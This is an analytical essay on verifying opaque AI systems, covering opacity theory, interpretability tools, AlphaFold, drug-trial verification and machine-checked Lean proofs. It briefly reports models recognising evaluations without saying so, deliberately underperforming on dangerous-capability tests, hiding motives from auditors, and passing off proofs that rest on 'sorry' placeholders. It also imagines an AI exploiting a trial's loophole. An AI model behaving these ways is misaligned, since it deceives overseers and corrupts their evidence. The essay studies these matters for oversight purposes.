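# The limits of independent verification for opaque AI systems

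## What independent verification is and what makes a system opaque

Independent verification of an AI system means that someone other than the system and its maker finds out whether its results are correct. This is a current problem because many AI systems are opaque. They give answers, often good ones, by steps that the people relying on them cannot follow.

Suppose a hospital runs chest scans through a model, and the model reports a tumour in a patient's left lung. A second party could check this in several ways. A radiologist could read the same scan without seeing the model's report. A surgeon could take a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. The hospital could scan again in three months to see whether the spot has grown. To test the model in general, someone could collect a few hundred old scans where a biopsy later settled the diagnosis, run the model on them and count its mistakes.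 These checks vary a lot in cost and in how conclusive they are. Radiologists miss tumours too, and waiting three months delays treatment if the model was right.

### Verification, and what passes for it

Verification means finding out whether a result is correct, or whether a system is reliable enough for a stated use, without assuming that the system's output is true. The verifier is the person, institution or machine that does the checking.

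Verifying a result and verifying a system are different jobs. A model that is right about 95 scans in 100 may still be wrong about this patient, and a model far too erratic for any hospital may happen to be right about her. The stated use matters as well. A model might be good enough to decide which scans a radiologist reads first and nowhere near good enough to replace the radiologist. The clause about say-so rules out the "97% confident" that the model prints beside its finding, and also any paragraph of fluent reasoning that comes with it, since both are just more output from the system under test. (People who build computer simulations use the word more narrowly. For them verification asks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and a separate step, validation, asks whether the answers fit the world. Here the one word covers both.)

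An explanation, by contrast, describes why the system produced its result. A model that reads lung scans might highlight the patch of lung that most influenced its report. This helps the radiologist know where to look, but the model would highlight the patch even if it were an old scar.

Replication, in the narrow sense of running the same thing again, is weaker still. The same model will usually give the same report on the same scan, so a rerun won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, though it can expose a corrupted file or a vendor who edited the output by hand. Certification is a body's formal approval, such as a regulator's decision to clear a device for sale. The approval alone doesn't show whether the body did a great deal of verification or only read the maker's paperwork.

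### Opaque to whom, and when

Most philosophical writing on opacity starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, such as weather models and computationally intensive quantum chemistry, where the computer takes far too many steps for any person or team to retrace.

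How opaque a process is depends on both the person and the time. One mathematician may need a proof step spelled out that another finds too trivial to mention, so the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another. Humphreys points out that if someone found exact solutions to equations that only brute computation can handle today, that computation would no longer be opaque. In a stronger sense, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings.

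One objection to making opacity relative to an agent is that nearly everything becomes opaque to somebody. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applied the notion to language models, and a reader asked whether it also covered refrigerators, MRI machines and the pasteurising of milk. Schliesser replied that it depends on circumstances, because the agent who counts is the one responsible for the decision. Another reader argued that a layman's ignorance does not matter if an expert can trace a spoiled batch of milk back to the fault. That seems right, and it suggests that for AI systems X should be the people who rely on the result, together with any experts they could realistically call on.

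A harder objection, which Beisbart (2021) raises in *Opacity thought through*, is that Humphreys never makes clear what the "relevant elements" are, and that either way of defining them has a problem. If a scientist divides a climate simulation into a few large chunks, such as the state of the model at each date, they can know every chunk, so the simulation is not opaque. Nobody could know all the elements if they were single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart would rather treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

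*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) had already tried to repair the definition by treating the process as an argument for its result. The relevant elements are then the steps of the argument. An agent may lack access to these steps, for example because the machine discards them faster than she can read. Or she may have a complete log but be unable to survey it, meaning to check every step in the time she has. Someone who knows a processor's circuitry can justify every step of a tiny program that prints a greeting. The same person can't do this for a program of ordinary size because it has too many steps, even though each step is no harder to understand.

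This repair is the most useful of the proposals for this report because it places opacity in the route from input to output and treats the correctness of the output as a separate question. *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) instead counts an algorithm as opaque when the agent lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output. On that definition, a legible program becomes opaque to anyone who disbelieves its answer. It seems better to keep opacity and correctness separate. A system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow its steps from input to output, whether or not they have verified the output.

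### Three sources of opacity

Humphreys's basic definition of opacity requires only that X lack some relevant knowledge of the system, whatever the reason. The remedy depends on the reason. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* drew the distinction between reasons that most later writers use.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The vendor of the scan reader may know which data went into it and how it weighs them, but withhold this for commercial reasons. Disclosure would solve this problem. A second source is lack of skill, when the vendor publishes everything but nobody at the hospital can understand it. Training or a consultant would help there. The third source is a process too long or too complex for any person to follow, which neither disclosure nor training can fix. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, this third source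 in Burrell's division is a variant of Humphreys's own notion of opacity.

A real product can easily have all of these problems at once, which is why promises of transparency so often disappoint. Publishing the model removes the secrecy but not the difficulty caused by its length. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that accounts following Humphreys keep attributing opacity to the limitations of the person examining the system, when not all of it comes from there. For example, a hospital can't inspect a model that its vendor keeps secret, however capable its staff are.

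Kenny Easwaran commented on Schliesser's essay that human experts are opaque too, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy acted as it did, but no auditor can do the same for a language model. This difference is real but a bit overstated, because the auditor reads memos and questions officials without ever inspecting their brains. Still, the auditor is familiar with the kinds of mistakes people make, and we are much less familiar with the kinds neural networks make.

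### What researchers can read from a neural network

A large neural network is opaque mainly because of its length and complexity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), its designers choose how it learns but not what it learns. What it learns is spread over billions of numbers that no one wrote and that mean nothing when read one at a time. Schliesser notes that the engineers are no better able than the users to survey the steps behind an output as it appears.

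Interpretability researchers try to change this by studying the inside of the network, and as of 2026 they can read some of what is there. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes between reading its input and writing its output. They trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into plain English and another to rebuild the activation from the English alone. They scored the pair on how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original.

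Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes what this method found in the company's Claude models. When completing a couplet, the model had settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme well before writing it. In a test of whether the model would do destructive things while coding, the translations showed signs that it had recognised the test 16% of the time, though it never wrote that it had. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and had automated auditors look for it. The tool raised the auditors' success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, but they still failed in most attempts.

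The readings can also be wrong. In one case the tool reported a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch that error by looking at the text, but a claim about the model's internal reasoning can't be checked that way, so Anthropic looks for corroboration by other methods. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result from testing the method on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A version that started its training from wholly implausible statements went on to produce 99.3% implausible statements, yet it rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the normal version. So a good reconstruction score does not show that the English is true, and, as noted earlier, a readable account of a system needs verifying as much as the result does.

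The other gap is that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these explanations are partial and concern the simpler processes. Even small networks have been hard to explain fully. In an example from Barez and colleagues, one team explained in 2023 what networks trained on group operations (a topic in abstract algebra) had learned, a second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete.

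Two leading laboratories have turned away from complete understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey attributes the shift partly to newer models' ability to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring what they write less effective.

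### Independence of access, interest and error

If the verifier cannot follow the system's steps, the evidence has to come from somewhere else, and then it matters who supplies and who judges it. A verifier may be independent in some ways but not others.

Independence of access means that the verifier can see the evidence it needs without the developer choosing it. A university group may have no stake in the outcome and have its own pathologists, but if it tests the scan reader only on scans the vendor picked, it may never see the cases where the model fails.

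Independence of interest means that the verifier gains nothing from a particular finding. A testing firm lacks this independence if the vendor will renew its contract only after a favourable report, even if the firm has the hospital's whole archive, excellent pathologists and scrupulous staff.

Independence of error means that the verifier's mistakes are no more likely where the checked system is mistaken. With V for the verifier and S for the system, judging the same cases:

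$$P(V \text{ wrong} \mid S \text{ wrong}) \le P(V \text{ wrong} \mid S \text{ right})$$

A public regulator with the full archive and no stake in the result could still lack independence of error if it checked the scan reader with a second model trained on the same scans and faulty labels. Strictly speaking, the radiologist probably lacks it too, because a faint tumour is hard for both people and machines to detect. In practice, independence of error comes in degrees, and the useful question is how far a given verifier falls short.

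### Infeasible is not impossible

A check is infeasible when it is possible in principle but beyond the time, money, skill or access that the verifier has. Taking a tissue sample from every patient whose scan the model reads would be infeasible, and also dangerous, since most of them are healthy. Other checks are impossible even in principle. Once a surgeon has removed a growth, nobody can observe whether leaving it would have harmed that patient.

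Humphreys insists on a similar distinction between what people can do in practice and what they can do in principle, and he criticizes philosophers who rely on the latter. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to reason from a future computer that calculates everything in no time. A weather forecast, for example, has to be finished before the weather arrives. Durán and Formanek interpret essential opacity in the same spirit. It is logically possible for a person to survey every step of a long computation, but human life is too short and human memory too limited. More money would not remove those limits, although it may pay for a different kind of check.

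Most limits on verifying AI come from the resources it requires. Barez and colleagues report that one tool for tracing a model's computations can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a model with nine billion parameters, and they call the job intractable for far larger frontier models. Anthropic's translation method generates hundreds of words or word-pieces for every activation it reads, so running it on all of a long transcript is impractical. Cheaper computing or a better method could ease both obstacles, so neither is a limit in principle. Whether verification is feasible therefore depends on who is verifying and when, much as opacity does. A regulator can pay for a thousand biopsied cases, for example, while a patient can perhaps afford one second opinion.

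## Whether a result can be checked without understanding how it was produced

If nobody can follow an opaque system's steps, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can verify its results either. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. To verify a result, a person must follow the steps that led to it.
2. Nobody can follow the steps of an opaque system.
3. So nobody can verify an opaque system's results.

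Premise 2 is close to true by definition, at least for the people who rely on the system, so the argument depends on premise 1. Many people accept something like premise 1. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, writes that current approaches to justifying an algorithm's output emphasise transparency, meaning an account of how its internal parts produce that output. Durán attributes part of the appeal to an analogy with mathematical proof. Mathematicians justify a theorem by surveying its proof, but nobody can survey a large computation, so a simulation looks like a proof that nobody has read.

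### Finding an answer and checking it

Factoring is a counterexample to premise 1. Suppose a machine reports that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Finding them by hand means trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and 83 is the 23rd prime on the list. Checking them takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factorisation

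$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287,$$

which reportedly cost him three years of Sundays. A patient schoolchild could confirm it in an afternoon, and it wouldn't matter whether the factors came from Cole, a neural network or a dream. (The multiplication doesn't show that both factors are prime, but a separate test for that is also quick.)

Some claims about an answer can be easy to check while others about the same answer are hard. A driver can easily add up the length of a proposed route through 500 towns, but confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder, and nobody knows a general method that stays fast as the number of towns grows.

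In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, which is the evidence and logic that support it. This distinction fits the factoring case. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies it to AI and describes a case where a neural network's opacity "was irrelevant" because a mathematical proof justified the result. It adds that in fields without proofs, something else has to justify the result.

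### Four routes that need no insight into the system

Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. The argument is left with the weaker claim that opacity rules out one way of verifying a result, so the verifier must find another. There are at least four others, each with its own requirements.

A result is easiest to check without understanding how it was produced when it comes with a certificate, which is extra material that makes checking easy. The factors of a number are a certificate for the claim that it isn't prime. For a theorem, the certificate is a formal proof, which Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* is a proof checked, in practice by a computer, all the way down to the basic rules of logic. Certificates only work for claims precise enough to check mechanically, and a person still has to confirm that the precise claim is the intended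 one. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a passing check certifies the artefact and not the author's claim, and no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. In a small trial of the paper's method, the software proved one reading of an ambiguous claim and refuted another. Legal judgments mostly lack certificates. A clerk can confirm that every case a ruling cites exists, but no mechanical check can settle whether a landlord gave "reasonable" notice.

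A verifier can also derive the result again by a different method. An engineer who distrusts a program's figure for the load on a bridge can work out a rough figure by hand. The second method must be practical and tend to go wrong in different places. A human verifier has no such method for a summary of material too long to read. Suppose an AI summarises 400,000 company emails, totalling 100 million words, for a team of lawyers. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6,700 hours to read them, which is more than three working years. The lawyers could look up the emails that the summary mentions, which would expose any that the AI invented. Omissions are much harder to catch. If the summary leaves out one damning email, a random sample of 1,000 emails has a 0.25% chance of including it. A second AI could read everything, but it might overlook the same email.

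Some predictions can be checked by waiting for the outcome. A forecast of rain tomorrow can be checked by tomorrow night, although it takes many days of forecasts to show that a forecaster's percentages, such as a 70% chance of rain, are right. Waiting works only if people can observe the outcome and it arrives while the answer still matters. The outcome of a 30-year sea level forecast will arrive too late for people who have to decide now how high to build a port's wall. Early results are of limited help. Suppose one model predicts a steady rise of 4 mm a year, and another predicts a total rise of $4t + 0.1t^2$ mm after $t$ years. The two predictions differ by 90 mm after thirty years, but by only 2.5 mm after five, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

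The remaining way to check a result is to examine the system's past answers to similar questions, where the truth is now known, rather than the new result itself. This requires enough past cases and some reason to think the new case resembles them. A one-off policy recommendation, such as whether a country should leave a currency union, meets neither condition. Hardly any country has faced that choice, those that did were in very different positions, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise. An excellent record on tax questions would not help much, because they differ too much from this one.

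### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Much of people's trust in opaque systems rests on track records. Durán and Formanek defend this basis for trust under the name *computational reliabilism*. Their view is a form of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People can trust their eyes without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists are likewise right to trust the results of a simulation when the simulation is a reliable process.

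Since nobody can survey the steps, evidence of reliability has to come from elsewhere. Scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match measurements, and whether they hold up when the assumptions change slightly. Experts can also judge whether the results are credible. Durán has since extended this view from simulations to algorithms in general. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI and argues that more transparency isn't always necessary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a similar position in astronomy, where researchers may establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings.

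The main objection is that reliability on past cases need not carry over to new ones. A system is only ever reliable over some mix of cases. If cases of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the mix, and the system gets a fraction $a_k$ of them right, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k.$$

Suppose 95% of the scans that the lung-scan model reads at a hospital are ordinary, and it reads 98% of those correctly. The other 5% show scarred lungs, and it reads only 38% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38, or 95%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have scarred lungs, the same model would be 68% accurate. The hospital's figure is correct but would badly mislead a patient with scarred lungs.

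A reliabilist can reply that the tests never showed the model to be reliable for scarred lungs, and that the testers should have measured each group separately. That's fair when the testers know which groups matter, but understanding helps with the groups nobody thought of. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. Anyone who knows this can work out that the thermometer will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, without testing it at that temperature. Ten thousand accurate readings taken in Paris would not show this. So a verifier can do without understanding, but loses a good way of telling which new cases a track record applies to.

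### AlphaFold's protein structures

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good test of these ideas. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Laboratories can measure this structure with X-rays and other methods, but the work is slow, expensive and not possible for every protein. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that the main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, mostly from experiments, and that AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million by 2024. Most scientists who use the predictions take them at face value.

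Researchers have no certificate for the protein structures AlphaFold predicts, because nobody knows a general principle of folding from which to derive a structure. They could measure any particular protein, but measuring them all would defeat the purpose of AlphaFold, so they have to rely on its track record.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that computational reliabilism can't handle cases where AlphaFold predicts a structure that nobody has measured, because there is no measurement to compare the prediction with and experts have no theory to judge it by. This seems too strong. In the CASP contests, organisers give competitors the amino acid chains of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, so predictions can be checked on structures that are new to the system. The better worry is whether the remaining proteins resemble the ones that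 laboratories have managed to measure. The measured proteins aren't a random sample, and people most want predictions for the ones that are hard to measure.

The paper's own interest is in whether these predictions are scientific knowledge. It sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it derives from theories, laws or mechanisms that are.
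- Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human being knows it or has any way of getting at it.

To support the second claim, the paper compares AlphaFold's users to someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, who knows the odds but doesn't know that the ticket will lose. The paper keeps the first two claims and drops the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's account, in which scientific knowledge doesn't depend on what individual scientists know or believe. On this view, AlphaFold may have found a principle of folding that is part of scientific knowledge even though nobody can read it.

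That may be right about knowledge, but a verifier can't check a prediction against a principle that nobody can read. Drug researchers often need less than knowledge. They use a predicted structure to generate candidate molecules and then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. If the structure is wrong, some of those molecules fail. The researchers can therefore verify the drug they hope to sell without ever verifying the structure. Someone who published the structure itself as a fact would have no such test to catch an error, and sceptics such as Terwilliger and colleagues have argued that experimental confirmation is still needed.

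Even a perfect record of predictions wouldn't show *how* proteins fold. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that reliably predicting a phenomenon's outcomes doesn't show that a model arrives at them the way the phenomenon does.

### The open-box fallacy

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a model for hospitals or courts before anyone can explain how it works internally. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators should sometimes approve it. They accept that looking inside a model provides useful evidence, but think it is a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition for using the model. They point out that societies have long authorised experts whose minds nobody could inspect. Licensing a surgeon requires exams, supervised practice, monitoring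 of her results and a way to take the licence back, but not "a theory of her cognition".

They also doubt that understanding always helps. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between what researchers could detect about a hazard inside a model and what the model did about it in its output.

The comparison with a surgeon is a good answer to anyone who demands complete transparency, but passing a test is stronger evidence about related tasks for a surgeon than for a model. Human abilities come in familiar combinations, and someone who can remove a gallbladder can presumably also count the instruments afterwards. A model's abilities are much more uneven, as Konrad and colleagues themselves stress. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex managerial problem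 correctly.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In another study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Other researchers found that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Surgeons also know when they are being examined, and hospitals deal with this by tracking patients' outcomes.

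Human experts also have something to lose. Scientists can exclude a colleague who commits misconduct, as *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* notes, but they can't do anything comparable to an AI agent. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that existing accounts of trust among scientists can cover opaque AI. A model's blind spot can also harm more patients than a single surgeon's, because it is present in every hospital that installs the model.

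Konrad and colleagues partly answer this by calling their analogy "institutional, not anthropomorphic". They claim only that similar institutions could govern models and surgeons, not that a model resembles a surgeon. They would approve a model for one specific use, with a named organisation responsible for it, and withhold approval if any of six conditions failed. The conditions include independent checks, monitoring after release, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. But much of this oversight is missing. In one review they cite, only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a forward-looking study of how the device performs once on the market. Until that changes, the surgeon analogy supports building the institutions more than it supports approving the models.

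### A cancer treatment that nobody understands

Doctors already tolerate a good deal of ignorance about how treatments work. They give paracetamol for fever, for example, without knowing its exact mechanism. In a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao asked how far this tolerance should go. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) describes the lecture as partly about the role of mathematical understanding in applying mathematics to the real world.

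文婷 (2026) recounts Terence Tao's thought experiment in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Someone asks an advanced AI for a cancer therapy that can pass a phase 3 trial, the large trial in patients that normally precedes approval. The AI proposes a mixture of unknown chemicals. A model predicts that the mixture kills cancer cells, the proof-checking program Lean verifies the mathematics, and the mixture passes its trial. But nobody knows how the AI found the mixture, or whether it is a real therapy or exploits a loophole in the trial. Tao asks, wouldn't you want at least one cancer specialist to understand how the therapy works, or one mathematician to follow the reasoning behind the model, or one scientist to understand the AI that found it, before you were injected?

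*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) reports critics' reply that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously take the treatment. The patient probably would, but dying people also reasonably take unverified treatments, so their willingness doesn't show that this one is verified.

The Lean certificate can confirm that the mixture kills cells *in the model*, but it can't confirm that the model resembles a human body. Tao points out in the lecture slides that proofs are unusual because checking them takes no real-world experiment. Checking a drug does take one, so verification depends almost entirely on the trial. Hullman argues that the whole scenario depends on the possibility that the AI exploited a weakness in the trial.

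Suppose a drug trial measured the size of tumours on scans. A chemical that made tumours absorb less contrast dye would make them look smaller without extending anyone's life. An ordinary drug might mislead doctors in this way by chance, but an AI that searches through millions of mixtures for one that will pass the trial is much more likely to find one that does.

Regulators could guard against this without understanding the mixture. They could require the formula to stay the same, have other people design a second trial that counts deaths instead of measuring tumours, and follow the patients for ten years. These steps still rely only on waiting for outcomes, and they would expose the dye trick. But somebody has to suspect that kind of trick first, and a pharmacologist who understood the mixture would know where to look. She could also make a reasonable guess about how it would affect children,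 pregnant women and people on other medicines, if the trial had left them out.

Hullman is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. She thinks defenders of understanding lose the argument when they let people treat it as a mere mental state, an optional addition to the cure. She wants someone who can explain what a claim rests on and respond when others challenge it. If patients start dying in the fourth year, a doctor who doesn't know how the mixture works can stop prescribing it, but would need more trials to find out whether a lower dose would be safe or which ingredient to remove.

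A recent real trial is a much milder case. In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that their personalised cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a phase 3 melanoma trial, and DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) notes that machine learning is used in designing the vaccine. Because the vaccine is personalised, the trial tested a procedure for making vaccines. The next patient will receive a vaccine that nobody has tried before, and the evidence for it is the procedure's record.

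### Which routes are open for which tasks

| Task | Certificate | Another method | Waiting for the outcome | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | Yes, the factors themselves | Unnecessary | Nothing to wait for | Unnecessary |
| Predicting a protein's structure | No | Yes, laboratory measurement, at a high cost | Only indirectly, if a drug based on it works | Yes, for proteins like those in the archive |
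| Reading a lung scan | No | Yes, a radiologist or a biopsy | Yes, but the delay may harm the patient | Yes, for similar patients |
| Finding a cancer treatment | For the mathematics only | Yes, a second trial of a different design | Yes, over several years | Yes, for patients like those in the trial |
| Legal judgment | No | Partly: another judge can decide the case afresh, but may simply disagree | Rarely | Weak, since people dispute the right answers |
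| 30-year forecast | No | Partly: other models, which may share assumptions | Too late | Very few past forecasts of that length |
| One-off policy recommendation | No | Partly: other analysts, who often disagree | Only for the policy that the government chose | No |
| Summary of material too long to read | For quotations, not for omissions | Not by a person | Rarely: an omission may never come to light | On shorter material, if the longer material is similar |

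## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to people

Opaque AI systems are easiest to verify in mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof regardless of what produced it. Mathematicians debated whether to trust computers with their proofs long before neural networks began writing proofs.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a shared border have the same colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them, which was more work than anyone could redo by hand.

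In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can check it for themselves, and that nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. So either the theorem had no proof in the old sense, or the mathematicians who accepted it were changing what "proof" means. He thought the computer run was a well-designed experiment that filled a gap in the argument. This made the theorem depend partly on evidence about a machine, though he did not say the theorem was false.

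Paul Teller replied a year later that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A proof that students can't follow is still a proof, so one that professors can't follow might be too. This is a fair point about the word, but it leaves the practical worry that mistakes survive more easily in an argument nobody reads. Georges Gonthier addressed much of this worry in 2005, when he completed a formal proof of the theorem in a program called Coq. His proof was no easier to survey, but mathematicians no longer had to trust code written specially for this theorem. They only had to trust a general-purpose checker, which they could also test on other proofs.

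### How Lean checks a proof

Coq and Lean are proof assistants, programs for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a person or an AI first writes a formal statement of the theorem, using definitions that go back step by step to a few basic notions. Next comes the proof object, which spells out every inference. People rarely write this object directly. They write short commands, called tactics, such as "simplify" or "try induction", and Lean expands them. Finally a small program called the kernel goes through the object and rejects it unless every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. (Technically, Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking the proof means checking that the object has the right type.)

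The tactics can therefore have bugs, and the author can be dishonest or a neural network, without compromising the result. Readers have to trust the kernel instead of the author. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the kernel is kept small so that people can audit it.

The proofs can be enormous. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for auditing Lean proofs, cites a 17-million-line proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Reading it full-time at one line every ten seconds would take more than twenty years.

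A file that Lean compiles isn't always a complete proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author assume a result without proving it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an audit that rejected 19 of one model's 44 compiled proofs on one set of problems because they relied on the placeholder. This kind of cheating is easy to catch, since Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

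### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A formal statement that differs from the one people had in mind is much harder to catch than an error in a proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements.

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For more than two centuries nobody could prove it. Suppose an AI formalises the claim for even numbers from 6 upwards. It needs a definition of a prime number, and the right one is

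$$p > 1 \ \text{ and, for every } d \text{ with } 1 < d < p,\ d \text{ does not divide } p.$$

Suppose the AI writes "for some $d$" instead of "for every $d$" in the definition of a prime. Then 9 counts as a prime, because 2 does not divide it. So does every other number from 3 upwards, since $p-1$ never divides $p$ when $p$ is 3 or more. The theorem now has a one-line proof: any even number $n$ from 6 upwards equals $3 + (n-3)$, and both parts are at least 3. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because it is valid for the statement as written, and the user sees a verified theorem called `goldbach`.

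A careful user could find the mistake without reading the proof, by trying to prove in Lean that 9 is not prime, but would have to think of that test.

Real formal statements contain similar errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a test problem about a strictly increasing list of numbers whose last term equals its first. No such list exists, so a prover can derive any conclusion from the premises. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 audit found hundreds of defects in the Lean problem sets researchers use to test AI, including other statements whose conditions nothing can meet.

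The remedy is for people to read the definitions slowly. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalised a result in quantum complexity theory. One of the mathematicians behind the original work and the project's own team traced the main theorem's definitions down to Lean's basic notions, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

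This arrangement worked very well in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

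On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The AI's algorithm has a running time of

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a much smaller factor. Since $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any fixed $c$. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, but any exponent that grows more slowly than $n$ is enough.

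Anthropic posted its own refutation, also with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The website hosting the paper lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

Other people quickly did the work that a kernel can't. Within a day, Szeider had checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. The blogger had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers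 for Sparse #SAT* (2026) already cites.

It helped that the result can be stated using only a few concepts that every complexity theorist knows, that there are many complexity theorists, and that the news was big enough for them to drop other work. The simpler proofs also gave them reason to believe the result without relying on OpenAI's Lean files.

Szeider's note also shows how easy it is to read too much into a correct theorem. He calculated that on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, the algorithm that achieves OpenAI's best bound tries every possibility. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm won't speed up scheduling software. The refutation matters to theory, though Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that researchers can still derive hardness results in much the usual way from a weaker 1990 hypothesis.

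### Ten verified results and one dispute

One of the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 was still in dispute four weeks later, although all ten came with Lean proofs. The proofs contained no `sorry`, used only the three standard axioms and passed a check by a second, independent kernel. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) contrasts the August release with an earlier success. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians posted a short version that they had checked themselves, and the result entered the literature in the ordinary way.

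To explain the difference, Kallel and El Louadi divide verification into three layers:

- **Derivational validity** is whether each step of the proof follows. The kernel checks this at almost no cost.
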